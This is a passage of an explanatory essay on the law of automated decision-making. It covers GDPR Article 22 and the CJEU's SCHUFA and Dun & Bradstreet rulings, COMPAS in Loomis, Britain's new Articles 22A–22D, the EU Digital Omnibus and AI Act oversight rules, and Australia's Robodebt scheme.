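Under Article 22, the decision no longer has to rest on a profile. An article by Covington lawyers in Privacy Laws & Business (2025) gives the example of a speeding fine issued purely on camera evidence, which is an automated decision even though nobody has evaluated the driver's character. Some scholars still read the old requirement into the text, which would make Article 22 a much narrower rule about profiling.

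A company or public body may take such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent. When the decision is based on a contract or consent, the person must at least be able to give her point of view, contest the decision and get a human to intervene. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain suitable protections of its own. Stricter limits apply to decisions based on sensitive data, such as data about health or religion. Other articles require the organisation to tell people that it is using automated decisions and to give them "meaningful information about the logic involved".

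These exceptions are broad. A lender can argue that it needs software to handle its volume of applications, or it can put a consent box on the form, which an applicant who needs money to fix a leaking roof will probably tick. Castets-Renard (2019), in *Accountability of Algorithms in the GDPR and Beyond*, thinks the exceptions leave companies and governments too much freedom, and doubts that the safeguards make up for it. The right to human intervention gives the applicant somebody to talk to, but that person may be unable to review the decision if it came from another company's data or from a model that nobody can interpret. Of the five conditions of real review, Article 22 provides for a person with some authority to intervene, but it cannot guarantee that this person will have the necessary information.

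### Prohibition or right

For years lawyers disagreed about whether Article 22 prohibits automated decisions outside the three exceptions or only gives people a right to refuse them. If it is a prohibition, a regulator can fine a bank whose software refuses loans unlawfully, even if no customer has complained. If it is a right, the bank may automate these decisions until a customer objects. Many customers will not know they can object, and Djeffal points out that a company might break the rule in the hope that nobody invokes it.

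The wording of Article 22 favours reading it as a right rather than a prohibition. It uses the phrase "shall have the right" and appears in a chapter called "Rights of the data subject". Thouvenin and colleagues, who supported this reading, added that companies must tell people about automated decisions "referred to in Article 22(1)". It would be strange to require companies to disclose decisions that the same paragraph forbids.

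However, the exception for consent makes little sense if Article 22 is only a right, because anyone willing to accept an automated decision could just not object. Even Thouvenin and colleagues called this a powerful argument. The Article 29 Working Party, the regulators' advisory body, took the article to be a prohibition, as did most scholars. An Austrian court and two Dutch courts agreed, but did not explain why.

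In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as SCHUFA after the credit agency involved, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that Article 22 lays down "a prohibition in principle", which can be breached even if the person affected does not invoke it. Article 22 is therefore similar in form to the French ban of 1978, but it has three exceptions that the French ban did not.

### One loan refusal in three versions

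The court's answer does not settle how much a human has to do before a decision stops being solely automated. To see why this matters, suppose the woman who needs a loan for her roof applies to a bank in the EU, and its software again marks her down for the five months without a salary.

In one version, no human is involved and she gets a refusal by email within a minute. This is a decision, it is solely automated, and it affects her significantly, so the bank has broken the law unless an exception applies. If the bank relies on a contract or on consent, it must give her a way to reach a human, explain that she was on parental leave, and contest the refusal. It must also tell her how the software reached its result.

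In another version a clerk approves the refusal, as he approves all of them. The bank will say that a human made the decision, so Article 22 does not apply. The Working Party's rule against "a token gesture" is meant to defeat this argument. A clerk who never changes anything does not count as human involvement, so the woman should have the same rights as if the software had acted alone. But she first has to find out that he never changes anything. The bank has told her by letter that a member of staff reviewed her application, and only the bank knows how often its clerks disagree with the software. The GDPR puts some of the burden on the bank, which must be able to demonstrate that it handles personal data lawfully. The regulation calls this duty "accountability", using the word more narrowly than Bovens does.

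In the remaining version, the clerk investigates. She notices that the salary stopped and restarted at the same employer, rings the applicant, and asks for a letter about the leave. She also has the authority to approve the loan. Whatever she decides, the decision is no longer solely automated, so Article 22 does not apply. If she still refuses the loan, the applicant cannot use Article 22 to demand review by another person or to contest the result. That seems fair, since the applicant has already had what the safeguards are supposed to provide.

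To comply, a bank must therefore either automate openly and provide the safeguards or pay for real review. Nominal review costs less than either option if nobody examines it closely.

Davis and Schwemer (2023), in *Rethinking Decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR*, criticise the Working Party's guidance for assuming that the decision is the last step in a process. A process can contain several decisions, and a machine may make an important one before any human sees the file. They would count a recommendation as a decision if it leads to a particular result for someone, but they acknowledge that this could make the word "solely" redundant. They discuss a hypothetical program that finds similar past cases for an official deciding a welfare claim. If its output counted as a decision, a good deal of ordinary office software might fall under Article 22.

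### SCHUFA and the location of the decision

SCHUFA is a private German company that tells lenders how likely people are to repay. It puts each person in a group with similar characteristics and assumes they will behave as the group has. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after SCHUFA had sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and to delete entries she believed were wrong.

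SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but would not say which factors it had used or how it had weighted them, because these were trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. Hesse's data protection commissioner rejected OQ's complaint in 2020. She went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether calculating the score was already an automated decision. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a website on constitutional law, the case was the Court of Justice's first opportunity to interpret Article 22.

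On the first of the three conditions, the court read "decision" broadly enough to cover the calculation of a credit score, relying on the mention of a "measure" in recital 71. The second was met because the processing was plainly automated. On the third, the effect on the person, the Wiesbaden court had found that banks refuse consumers with an insufficient score a loan in almost all cases. If a lender "draws strongly" on the score in this way, the score itself significantly affects the applicant and is therefore a decision, even though another company sends the refusal.

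The court also considered what would follow if only the lender's action counted as a decision. SCHUFA would then have no duty to explain the logic of the score. The lender might have that duty, but could not fulfil it because it generally does not know how SCHUFA calculates the score, so OQ could not get the explanation from either company. The court said this would leave a gap in legal protection and create a risk that companies would circumvent Article 22.

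This is the problem of many hands, and the court solved it by making the party that knows the reasons answerable for them. It did not examine whether anyone at the bank had thought about OQ's application. On its reasoning this hardly mattered, because the automated score had determined the outcome before the bank received the file. A lender's clerk in this position may have full authority to ignore the score, but he lacks the information to judge it, and the almost automatic refusals suggest that he rarely overrules it.

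The ruling sets no threshold for how "strongly" a lender must rely on a score. Refusing low-scoring applicants in almost all cases is enough, but a lender that approves a third of them might fall outside the ruling, and lenders could add other factors to their procedures partly for that reason. The argument about the gap also depended on separate companies producing the score and deciding on the loan. A bank that calculates its own scores has both the duty to explain and the information to do it, so it is less clear that its internal score would count as a decision in itself.

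OQ did not win outright. SCHUFA could still rely on a national law that authorised its scoring. The Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that the German provision, which regulated the use of scores but not their calculation, qualified as such a law, and the Court of Justice left that question to the German judges. Even a complete victory over SCHUFA would have got OQ an explanation and perhaps a corrected score, but not a loan, which only a lender could give her.

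### What the company must explain

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found that she could not be relied on to pay. When she asked why, the agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". The information it sent her actually suggested that her credit was very good.

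An Austrian court held in October 2019 that the agency had not explained enough to CK. The judgment became final, but the agency sent her nothing more. The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the judgment, decided that she had already received the information she was owed. CK sued again. A court-appointed expert said that she needed at least her own data, the formula, the value assigned to each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert said the agency should also give her a list of scores produced under the same rule during the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

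In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union confirmed "a genuine right to an explanation", which Castets-Renard and others had argued the GDPR did not contain. The company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would qualify. The court suggested that telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. The agency also had to explain why it had shown CK a good rating but had apparently given the phone company a bad one.

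Companies can no longer refuse to explain a decision simply by claiming a trade secret. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal one, it must give the information to the regulator or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. Austria had a rule that generally denied access whenever a business secret was at stake, and the EU Court of Justice held that EU law does not allow such a rule.

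The ruling gives people much of what they need to question a decision. The woman with the leaking roof could learn that she would have got the loan if her salary had not stopped for five months. She could then reply that she was on parental leave, and an ombudsman could ask whether the bank should hold that against her. The explanation would not answer that question, because it describes how the model treats the gap, not why the bank thinks this is fair. The lawyers writing in Privacy Laws & Business, two of whom had represented Dun & Bradstreet in the case, note that the court did not elaborate on how companies should describe their "procedure and principles". Companies may therefore give explanations with little detail at first. CK's experience suggests that such explanations can delay a customer for years, since more than five years passed between her first court victory and this ruling.

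The right also depends on the decision being automated in the sense of Article 22, so it does not apply to the clerk who investigates. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act partly covers such cases. It gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation uses the output of certain high-risk AI systems to make a decision that seriously affects them, even if the decision is not solely automated. The organisation must describe the role the system played.

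### The judge and the risk score

American courts have used something like the "crime coefficients" that Thyraud mentioned in 1977. Northpointe's COMPAS tool, which critics found biased, estimates how likely an offender is to commit another crime. The Wisconsin Supreme Court considered its use at sentencing in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016).

Prosecutors had charged Eric Loomis in 2013 over a drive-by shooting in La Crosse. The ABA Journal's *Judges can consider predictive data on risk of reoffending in limited circumstances* reports that he denied taking part and said he only drove the car afterwards. He did not contest a charge of taking the car without its owner's consent and pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer. The judge, who had a COMPAS report, sentenced him to six years. Loomis argued that using the score at sentencing violated his right to due process.

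The Wisconsin court unanimously ruled against him, but it limited how judges may use the score. They may not use it to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, but it may be one factor in choosing offenders for alternatives to prison, judging whether it is safe to supervise someone in the community, and setting the terms of probation. MPR News' *Wisconsin Supreme Court allows offender risk test that considers gender* (2016) adds that judges should explain that the report is only one of many things they considered. In Loomis's case, the sentencing judge had said that other, independent factors supported the score. According to equivant's *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, a summary by the company that sells COMPAS, the court concluded from this that the score had not determined the sentence.

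The French Act of 1978 would not have allowed this, because it barred judges from basing a decision even partly on such a profile. The Wisconsin approach is also quite different from the one in SCHUFA, where the European court considered what usually happens to people with low scores. The Wisconsin court considered the reasons one judge gave for one sentence. Such reasons are easier for an appeal court to examine, but they are weaker evidence of what influenced the judge. Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* quotes the law professor Christopher Slobogin, who noted that, all else being equal, a high score will make a minimum sentence much less likely, even though the court says the score is not determinative. The independent factors may not be fully independent either, because risk scores normally take account of a person's criminal record. A judge who cites the record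 in support of the score may be counting the same facts twice.

Still, Loomis had protections that OQ and CK lacked. A named judge with full power to disregard the score sentenced him and gave reasons, and a higher court could have overturned the sentence. The weakness was the judge's information, because a judge who cannot tell how the tool reached its score has little basis for deciding how much weight to give it.

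## The loosening of the ban in Britain and the dispute in the EU

On 5 February 2026 Britain replaced its version of Article 22 with four new articles, 22A to 22D. British companies and public bodies may now let software alone make most significant decisions about people, provided they offer certain safeguards. The EU is still debating a smaller change. In both places these rules stop applying once a human is meaningfully involved, so people's protection depends largely on what counts as meaningful involvement and which other laws cover decisions that a human signs.

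### The new British rule

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 wrote the change into the UK GDPR, Britain's version of the regulation.

- Article 22A defines the terms. A decision is solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Regulators had long read the old law this way, but the old text did not mention meaningful involvement.
- Article 22B keeps tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data, such as data about health.
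- Article 22C contains the safeguards, which Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, lists as information about the decision, a chance to make representations, human intervention, and a way to contest the result.
- Article 22D lets a minister, with Parliament's approval, make regulations on what does or does not count as meaningful human involvement. The definition on which the other articles depend could therefore change without a new Act.

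Suppose the woman with the leaking roof applies for an office job at a British company. The company receives 300 applications, and its software rejects 280 of them overnight. It rejects hers because it counts her five months of parental leave against her.

| Question | Old Article 22 | Articles 22A to 22D |
|---|---|---|
| Can software alone reject her? | Only if this is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it, or she has given explicit consent | Yes, on most of the usual legal grounds for using personal data |
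| What must the company tell her? | That it automates such decisions, and something meaningful about the logic | The same, plus information about the decision it took on her |
| What can she do about it? | Give her point of view, get a human to intervene, contest the rejection | The same |
| What if the software uses her health data? | The company needs her explicit consent or a substantial public interest set out in law | The company needs her explicit consent, or a substantial public interest combined with a contract or legal authority |
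| What if a recruiter really reviews her file first? | The article does not apply | The articles do not apply |

Under the old rule, the company would have struggled to find an exception. No law authorised it to reject people by software, and the validity of consent is doubtful when refusing might lose an applicant the job. The exception for contracts required the automated decision to be "necessary". The Article 29 Working Party had accepted that an employer with tens of thousands of applications might need software to sift them, but that need is harder to justify for 300 applications, which a recruiter can read.

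The company can now rely on its "legitimate interests", meaning ordinary business reasons that it has weighed against applicants' interests. It no longer has to explain why a person could not have made the decision. The woman's remedies are nearly the same as before, but they are now almost her only protection. A regulator can penalise the company for failing to offer them, though usually not for automating the rejection.

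There is a respectable case for loosening the ban. The old rule gave an employer without an exception a reason to pay someone to click "reject" 280 times. An employer allowed to automate the decision openly has less need for such token review, and an applicant may be better off with an acknowledged machine decision and a real appeal than with a recruiter who never opened her file. But token review can still save money, and the appeal helps only people who use it, while most rejected applicants apply somewhere else.

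British applicants also cannot count on the EU court's recent judgments in SCHUFA, on credit scores, and Dun & Bradstreet, on explanations. British courts may consider these judgments but do not have to follow them.

### What the regulator counts as involvement

The British data protection regulator, then the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) and now the Information Commission, updated its draft guidance on 31 March 2026. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) uses "ADM" to mean solely automated decisions with significant effects. To count as meaningfully involved, a reviewer should have the ability and authority to change the decision, understand the system's logic and limitations, and consider the data behind the result. The review must happen before the decision takes effect.

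This applies to every decision. Checking a sample is not enough, because no human is involved in the decisions outside it. Designing the system or typing in the data doesn't count as human involvement. In an example from the ICO, a bank's decisions on credit limits are solely automated because an algorithm sets the limits and staff look at a case only if the customer challenges it.

Of the five conditions of real review, the draft covers authority and information well. Its only requirement on time is that the review come early enough, and it does not specify how long a reviewer should spend. It also does not cover how often reviewers overrule the system or what happens to those who approve carelessly. Organisations should keep a record of how the human was involved. This could expose a clerk who approved 280 rejections in an hour, but only if the record includes times and results.

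In one of the ICO's examples, an employer's clocking-in system flags someone for repeated lateness, and an HR manager issues a warning after reviewing the data. The ICO accepts this as meaningful involvement a little too readily. It may be meaningful if the manager asks about cancelled trains or a faulty clock and sometimes decides against a warning, but a manager who only confirms that the system counted correctly adds very little.

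The draft also distinguishes a machine's decision from a rule that a human has set in advance. If a shop accepts only certain payment cards, the shop has made that decision and its card reader applies it. This seems right for payment cards but could produce odd results in hiring. If a manager tells the software to reject anyone with a gap of more than three months, the company might argue that the manager made the decision and Article 22C does not apply. The woman would then have fewer rights against a crude rule than against a model that weighed the same gap along with fifty other factors. A regulator could answer that the draft's term is "a simple rule", and that judging someone's work history is not simple. It would be better if the final version settled this.

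### What British organisations do now

The ICO published an assessment of the draft guidance's likely costs and benefits alongside the draft. *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) finds that organisations apply human involvement inconsistently and that many are unsure when the rules cover them. The evidence comes mostly from other bodies' surveys and is patchier than the conclusion suggests.

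In 2024 only 1 per cent of British businesses handling digital personal data reported using solely automated decisions, though the figure for large firms was 10 per cent. The ICO says many organisations describe their systems as "decision support" or "AI-enabled analytics", and concludes that solely automated decisions are rare because many systems keep some human involvement. This conclusion doesn't quite follow, because that involvement may fall well short of meaningful. Companies also have a reason to describe their systems this way, since a system that only supports decisions does not trigger the safeguards.

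The figures for finance show how loosely people use the terms. Three quarters of financial firms reported using AI in 2024, and 55 per cent of their AI applications involved automated decisions, but the ICO puts the fully autonomous share at 2 per cent. The survey's definition of an automated decision was evidently broader than Article 22A's, so the figures don't show how many refused loans now come with a right to human intervention.

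Among businesses that use AI of any kind, 84 per cent said they checked its output, 67 per cent reported significant checking, and 2 per cent reported no oversight. These figures are self-reported, and the ICO does not say how often a check changed the result, which would have been more informative.

In a government survey that the ICO cites, 91 per cent of adults were concerned that computers would increasingly make important decisions about them without human input. In research on recruitment that the ICO commissioned in 2025, participants cared strongly about fairness and human oversight and worried about fully automated hiring. They knew little about how such systems worked and wanted employers to say clearly when they were using one. Of these findings, the wish for disclosure matters most for Article 22C, because an applicant who gets a standard email has no reason to ask for human intervention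 unless someone tells her that no human made the decision.

### Officials and the duty to inquire

If an official reviews a recommendation, Article 22C no longer applies, however much the software influenced the result. Huq argues that an older rule can partly fill this gap for public bodies. The rule comes from *Tameside*, a House of Lords case reported in 1977 that did not involve computers.

The council in Tameside, near Manchester, had agreed to replace its grammar schools, which select pupils by ability, with comprehensives. After a local election the new councillors decided to keep the grammar schools. This meant choosing pupils before the school year began, and teachers were threatening not to cooperate. The education secretary thought the council was acting unreasonably and ordered it to go back to the original plan.

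The minister lost. Lord Diplock considered whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The minister had the authority to decide and knew about the teachers' threat, but he had not found out whether the council could run a tolerable selection without them.

Huq wants courts to apply the same duty when officials rely on AI. An official would still have to make reasonable inquiries into the facts of the case, but the authority would also have to inquire into whether the system was suitable and reliable. The more an official relies on the system, the more the authority should find out about it. If a benefits officer stops a payment because of a fraud score, for example, the authority should be able to show that someone had asked what data the system learned from, whether anyone had tested it on similar claims,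 and how often it was wrong. The law firm Browne Jacobson gives councils similar advice in *AI in local decision making*, warning them about inputs they do not fully understand from shared databases and outside suppliers.

This would help with the information condition, and it puts the duty on the institution. The benefits officer cannot test a model, but the department can, or it can refuse to buy one it cannot test.

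But courts enforce the duty lightly. In a 2014 case about the reburial of Richard III, the High Court explained that what to look into, and how far, is mainly up to the authority. Even if further inquiries would have been sensible, a court steps in only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough. Paul Craig, who wrote a leading textbook on administrative law, doubts that this standard is strict enough for AI and suggests closer scrutiny where a system threatens fundamental rights or other important interests. Huq replies that the existing standard can adapt, because once an authority relies heavily on a recommendation, the system's reliability becomes central to whether the decision was rational.

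Craig's worry seems justified in practice, at least for routine cases. A department that has a supplier's test report on file could probably persuade a court that it had inquired, even if the tests were poor. The person affected also has to discover that software played a part and find the money for a court case, and even if she wins, the court may only send the decision back to the same department to make again. Since 2024, central government has had to publish details of algorithmic tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public. The register listed more than 100 systems by November 2025, including one that scores risk in Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit. A claimant can learn from the register that such a tool exists, but usually not whether it affected her own claim.

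The *Tameside* duty does not apply to private companies, so a bank or employer whose staff review every recommendation does not owe it to the people it turns down, though it must still obey discrimination law and the rest of data protection law. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026), Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called the law "patchy and confused" and found that it leaves some people without redress. The committee also objected that developers have too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations using their systems, though those organisations are often less able to spot the risks.

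### The dispute over Article 22 in the EU

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. It would have replaced the right in Article 22 not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a rule that organisations may take such decisions only under the existing three exceptions. It would also have let a company use the exception for contracts even if a human could have made the decision.

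The first change is less dramatic than it looks, because the Court of Justice had already held that Article 22 is a prohibition, and "may only" expresses a prohibition at least as clearly as "shall have the right". Removing the word "right" could still matter symbolically, and perhaps in court, to someone suing in their own name.

The clause about contracts would change more. An EU employer with 300 applications could no longer be denied the exception merely because a recruiter had time to read them. The argument for the clause is that a human could make almost any decision if the company hired enough people, so a strict reading leaves the exception nearly useless and lenders unsure whether their ordinary business is legal. The argument against it is that asking whether a human could make the decision is what makes a company justify leaving humans out. With the clause, EU rules on private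 contracts would be fairly close to Britain's, but a public office that wanted to automate benefit decisions would still generally need a law allowing it.

Industry supported the package, mostly on broader grounds. In *Digital omnibus* (2026), DIGITALEUROPE welcomed it as a first step towards simpler rules, but complained that it was "largely an administrative clean-up". According to SCL's *EDPB and EDPS issue opinion on Digital Omnibus* (2026), the EU's data protection authorities raised serious concerns about the changes to data protection law in a joint opinion adopted on 11 February 2026.

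The Council of the EU, where member states' governments negotiate, produced its first compromise text on 20 February. The *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed the apparent removal of the change to Article 22. In May, BSA's *Joint Industry Statement* urged governments to keep the proposal ambitious, arguing that overlapping and contradictory rules impose needless costs and hold back innovation.

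The draft of 22 June in the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026) brings back part of the change. It restores the "right not to be subject" to automated decisions, the wording campaigners wanted. But its explanatory text also states that a company may automate a decision needed for a contract even if a human could make it, which gives companies back the more useful clause. If several automated methods would work equally well, the company should choose the less intrusive one, so it compares automated methods only with each other.

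The June draft also softened the Commission's proposal on people's right to see the data an organisation holds on them. The Commission wanted to let organisations refuse requests that abuse this right for purposes other than data protection. The draft would require them to demonstrate an abusive intention. This matters for automated decisions because a rejected applicant may want her data to prove discrimination, and an employer could say that this purpose is not data protection. Turki (2026), on netzpolitik.org's *Digitaler Omnibus* page, describes a European Trade Union Institute study that concluded the Commission's proposal would weaken workers' data rights. Uber drivers have used requests to see their data to defend those rights.

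The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Ireland's trade minister, Helen McEntee, promised to "simplify and streamline" the rules while keeping high standards of privacy (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, 2026). The public argument that followed paid little attention to Article 22. It was mostly about cookie banners and about letting companies train AI on personal data, which the campaign group noyb called "digital expropriation" (*AI*, 2026).

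None of this is law yet. The European Parliament has yet to adopt its position. Cornelißen (2026), citing netzpolitik.org in *Daten-Omnibus*, expects it to do so in February 2027, though the EU's heads of government had asked for a deal by the end of 2026. A joint draft report by two parliamentary committees in June largely preserves the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier committee draft, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). If Parliament adopts that approach, it may have to bargain with the governments over the contract clause.

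### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that build high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include many of those that sort job applicants, score borrowers or assess claims for public benefits. The requirement applies even if the software only makes recommendations and a human makes every final decision.

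The builder must put some oversight measures into the system and may leave others for the customer to carry out. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee the system must be able to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and watch for faults;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse it, or decide not to use the system at all;
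- stop the system safely.

For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits, two competent people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Under Article 26, an organisation using a high-risk system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them.

Article 14 goes further than Article 22, which mostly does not address the danger the Commission raised in 1992, that people will defer to the machine. But the remedy is rather weak, because a recruiter who knows about automation bias may still have only forty seconds per file. Article 14 sets no minimum review time and no expected rate of disagreement with the system. The system's builder can provide a good override button but cannot control whether the employer punishes people for pressing it.

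Article 14 also does not apply yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026 for uses such as hiring and credit. The Council approved an amendment on 29 June, according to EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, and it took effect in July. It moved the start date to 2 December 2027 for those uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI that forms part of regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts. The postponement gives companies more time to prepare, but it also means that recruiters in the EU can approve software's rejections of job applicants for another sixteen months without Article 14 applying.

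## Robodebt: benefit debts raised without an official's judgement

These European rules did not apply in Australia, where the federal government claimed debts from people on benefits with little human judgement. From July 2015 to November 2019, it raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. Many of them owed nothing. The software only did arithmetic that officials had chosen, although the press's name for the scheme, Robodebt, suggests that a computer was to blame.

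### How the software produced a debt

The Department of Human Services paid benefits through an agency called Centrelink. Claimants reported their earnings every fortnight, and each fortnight's benefit depended on what they had earned in it. The tax office had a different record, of what employers had paid each person over a year. The scheme combined the two as follows:

1. A computer compared a person's annual pay in the tax records with the earnings the person had reported to Centrelink, and flagged any difference.
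2. The department wrote to the person, asking them to check the tax figure and explain the difference, usually through a website.
3. If the person did not enter their earnings for each fortnight, the software spread the annual pay evenly over the year.
4. The software worked out how much benefit the person should have received on that average income, and treated anything above it as a debt.
5. The department demanded the money, in some cases with a penalty on top, and used debt collectors.

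Suppose a man earns A$1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights. He then loses his job and claims unemployment benefit for the other 13 fortnights of the year, while earning nothing. He reports all of this correctly, so he owes nothing. His tax record shows A$13,000 for the year, an average of A$500 a fortnight.

Around 2015, the main unemployment benefit fell by roughly 50 cents for each dollar earned between A$100 and A$250 a fortnight, and by 60 cents for each dollar above that. An income of A$500 a fortnight would reduce the benefit by A$225 (A$75 plus A$150). Over 13 fortnights, the software would calculate a debt of A$2,925.

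| Period | What happened | What averaging showed |
|---|---|---|
| First 13 fortnights | Earned A$1,000 a fortnight, claimed nothing | Earned A$500 a fortnight, claimed nothing |
| Last 13 fortnights | Earned nothing, received the full benefit | Earned A$500 a fortnight, received A$225 a fortnight too much |
| Whole year | Earned A$13,000, owed nothing | Earned A$13,000, owed A$2,925 |

The annual total is correct in both columns, and only the timing is wrong. Averaging is reliable for someone who earns about the same every fortnight, but many people claim unemployment benefit because their earnings have stopped.

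The man could get rid of the debt by entering his real fortnightly earnings, if he could still prove them. The scheme covered payments as far back as 2010–11, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's banking regulator. Some of the debts were older than the period for which the tax office tells people to keep records. He might also see that the annual figure in the letter was right and think he had nothing to explain. In *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system*, the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, Glenn (2017), recommended warning people that if they did not enter the details, the department would average their income and the resulting debt might be less accurate.

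The department was claiming the money, so it should have had to prove the debt, but the scheme required the recipient to disprove it. Extracts from the official inquiry published by Self-Employed Australia, an advocacy group, show that internal legal advice apparently also assumed that if averaging produced a debt, the recipient must have failed to report a change in income. The inquiry called this "an extraordinary assumption", because averaging could not prove a debt, let alone an offence. Under that advice, the warehouse worker could have faced a penalty for failing to report wages he never received.

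### The checks that the department removed

The department had compared tax and benefit records for years before Robodebt. Its older system, fully rolled out in 2004, found about 300,000 discrepancies a year. Staff investigated the 20,000 or so that looked most likely to involve an overpayment, and left the rest because checking them by hand cost too much.

The officials who proposed the new scheme saw the remaining 280,000 as uncollected money. The inquiry disagreed, according to the same extracts, because a discrepancy does not necessarily mean an overpayment, and staff had probably already found most of the real overpayments in the files they had reviewed. The department was therefore hoping to find large sums in the files that its own selection had ranked as least promising.

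Robodebt removed staff from the process in stages. The first version, from July 2015, was still officially a "manual" programme. The online version replaced it from July 2016 and could send an estimated 20,000 notices a week, about as many cases as staff had previously investigated in a year.

An officer under the old system could at least ask for more evidence and decide that there was no debt. The online version often had no reviewer, so the five conditions of real review had no one to apply to. People could still ring Centrelink, but the staff they reached had little influence on the scheme. The *Report* of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended consulting frontline staff properly about new programmes and giving them better ways to report problems.

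The department also had a financial reason not to make the process easier. A Senate committee pointed out that the department recovered more money when people found it harder to prove their real income.

### Who knew that averaging was unlawful

In 2014, before the scheme began, the Department of Social Services (which was in charge of benefits policy) obtained internal advice that the law did not allow debts calculated in this way. Information Age's *Commission finds serious corrupt conduct in robodebt rollout* reports that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, knew of the advice.

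In February 2015 officials sent ministers a minute about the proposal. Scott Morrison, the social services minister and later prime minister, signed it on 20 February. The version that went to Cabinet left out income averaging and the legal obstacle, according to LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings*. Cabinet therefore approved the measure without the facts that showed it needed a new law.

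Complaints reached the newspapers at the end of 2016. On 10 January 2017 Gladman, a lawyer at Human Services, emailed a senior colleague that the arguments for averaging were "weak" and urged the department to get advice quickly from the Australian Government Solicitor, the government's own law firm. InDaily's *Govt robodebt legal advice 'lame, unconvincing'* (2023) quotes the email, in which Gladman also said that people "at the highest levels" of the department were considering the issue, but averaging continued for almost three more years.

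The Ombudsman investigated the scheme in the same year and might have stopped it, but a later anti-corruption inquiry found that Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, had intentionally misled the investigation. The Ombudsman's April 2017 recommendations were mostly about clearer letters, better help with evidence, reassessing debts, and evaluating the scheme before expanding it.

Recipients could also appeal to a tribunal, and from 2017 one of its members, Terry Carney, ruled repeatedly that averaging did not prove a debt. These rulings helped the people who had appealed, but hardly anyone else heard about them. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that the tribunal's successor publish its important first-instance decisions on social security, and that the departments set up systems to alert senior officials to such rulings. Because advice that stays in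 draft is easy to ignore, the commission also recommended a three-month limit for either finalising draft legal advice or recording why it had not been finalised.

In 2018 the head of Human Services, Renée Leon, raised concerns about the scheme's lawfulness with the department's chief lawyer. In November 2019, after Deanna Amato challenged her debt in the Federal Court, the government agreed to orders declaring the use of averaging unlawful and announced that it would stop raising debts from averaging alone.

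Formally, the scheme had plenty of forums in Bovens's sense. Cabinet could have rejected it, the Ombudsman could have exposed it, and the tribunal did overturn individual debts. But Cabinet and the Ombudsman depended on officials for their information, and some of those officials misled them or left out the most important facts.

### Refunds and settlements

In May 2020 the government scrapped the scheme and promised to repay 470,000 debts in full. In June 2021 the Federal Court approved a class action settlement worth about A$1.87 billion, mostly in refunds and cancelled debts, with A$112 million in compensation. The judge, Bernard Murphy, called the scheme "a massive failure of public administration". In October 2022 a new government dropped its claims against 197,000 people whose cases were still under review.

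The 2021 settlement did not account for what the Royal Commission later uncovered, and lawyers for the victims successfully appealed. On 23 June 2026 another Federal Court judge, Jonathan Beach, approved a second settlement of A$548.5 million, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). About 125,000 people will share A$475 million of it, an average of A$3,800 each. SBS News puts the scheme's total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, while the 2015 budget had forecast that the scheme would recover A$1.5 billion.

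The commission for Omni Bridgeway, the company that financed the case, is still in dispute. The company expected A$71 million, and the court halved that amount. Caulfield (2026), in *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*, reported in August that the company was challenging the decision.

Victims are due to receive compensation before the end of 2026, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. Katherine Prygodicz, who launched the class action, had twice received demands for a debt of more than A$14,000. Parliament passed a law in September, listed in OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026), so that the compensation will not count as income. Otherwise, Centrelink might have cut people's benefits because of the payouts.

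Money cannot repair some of the harm. People went without food, and families told the inquiries about relatives who had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. The Royal Commission concluded that "people were traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money" (reprinted in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, 2023). Taxpayers paid the bill, so it puts no pressure on the officials who designed the scheme.

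### Findings against individuals

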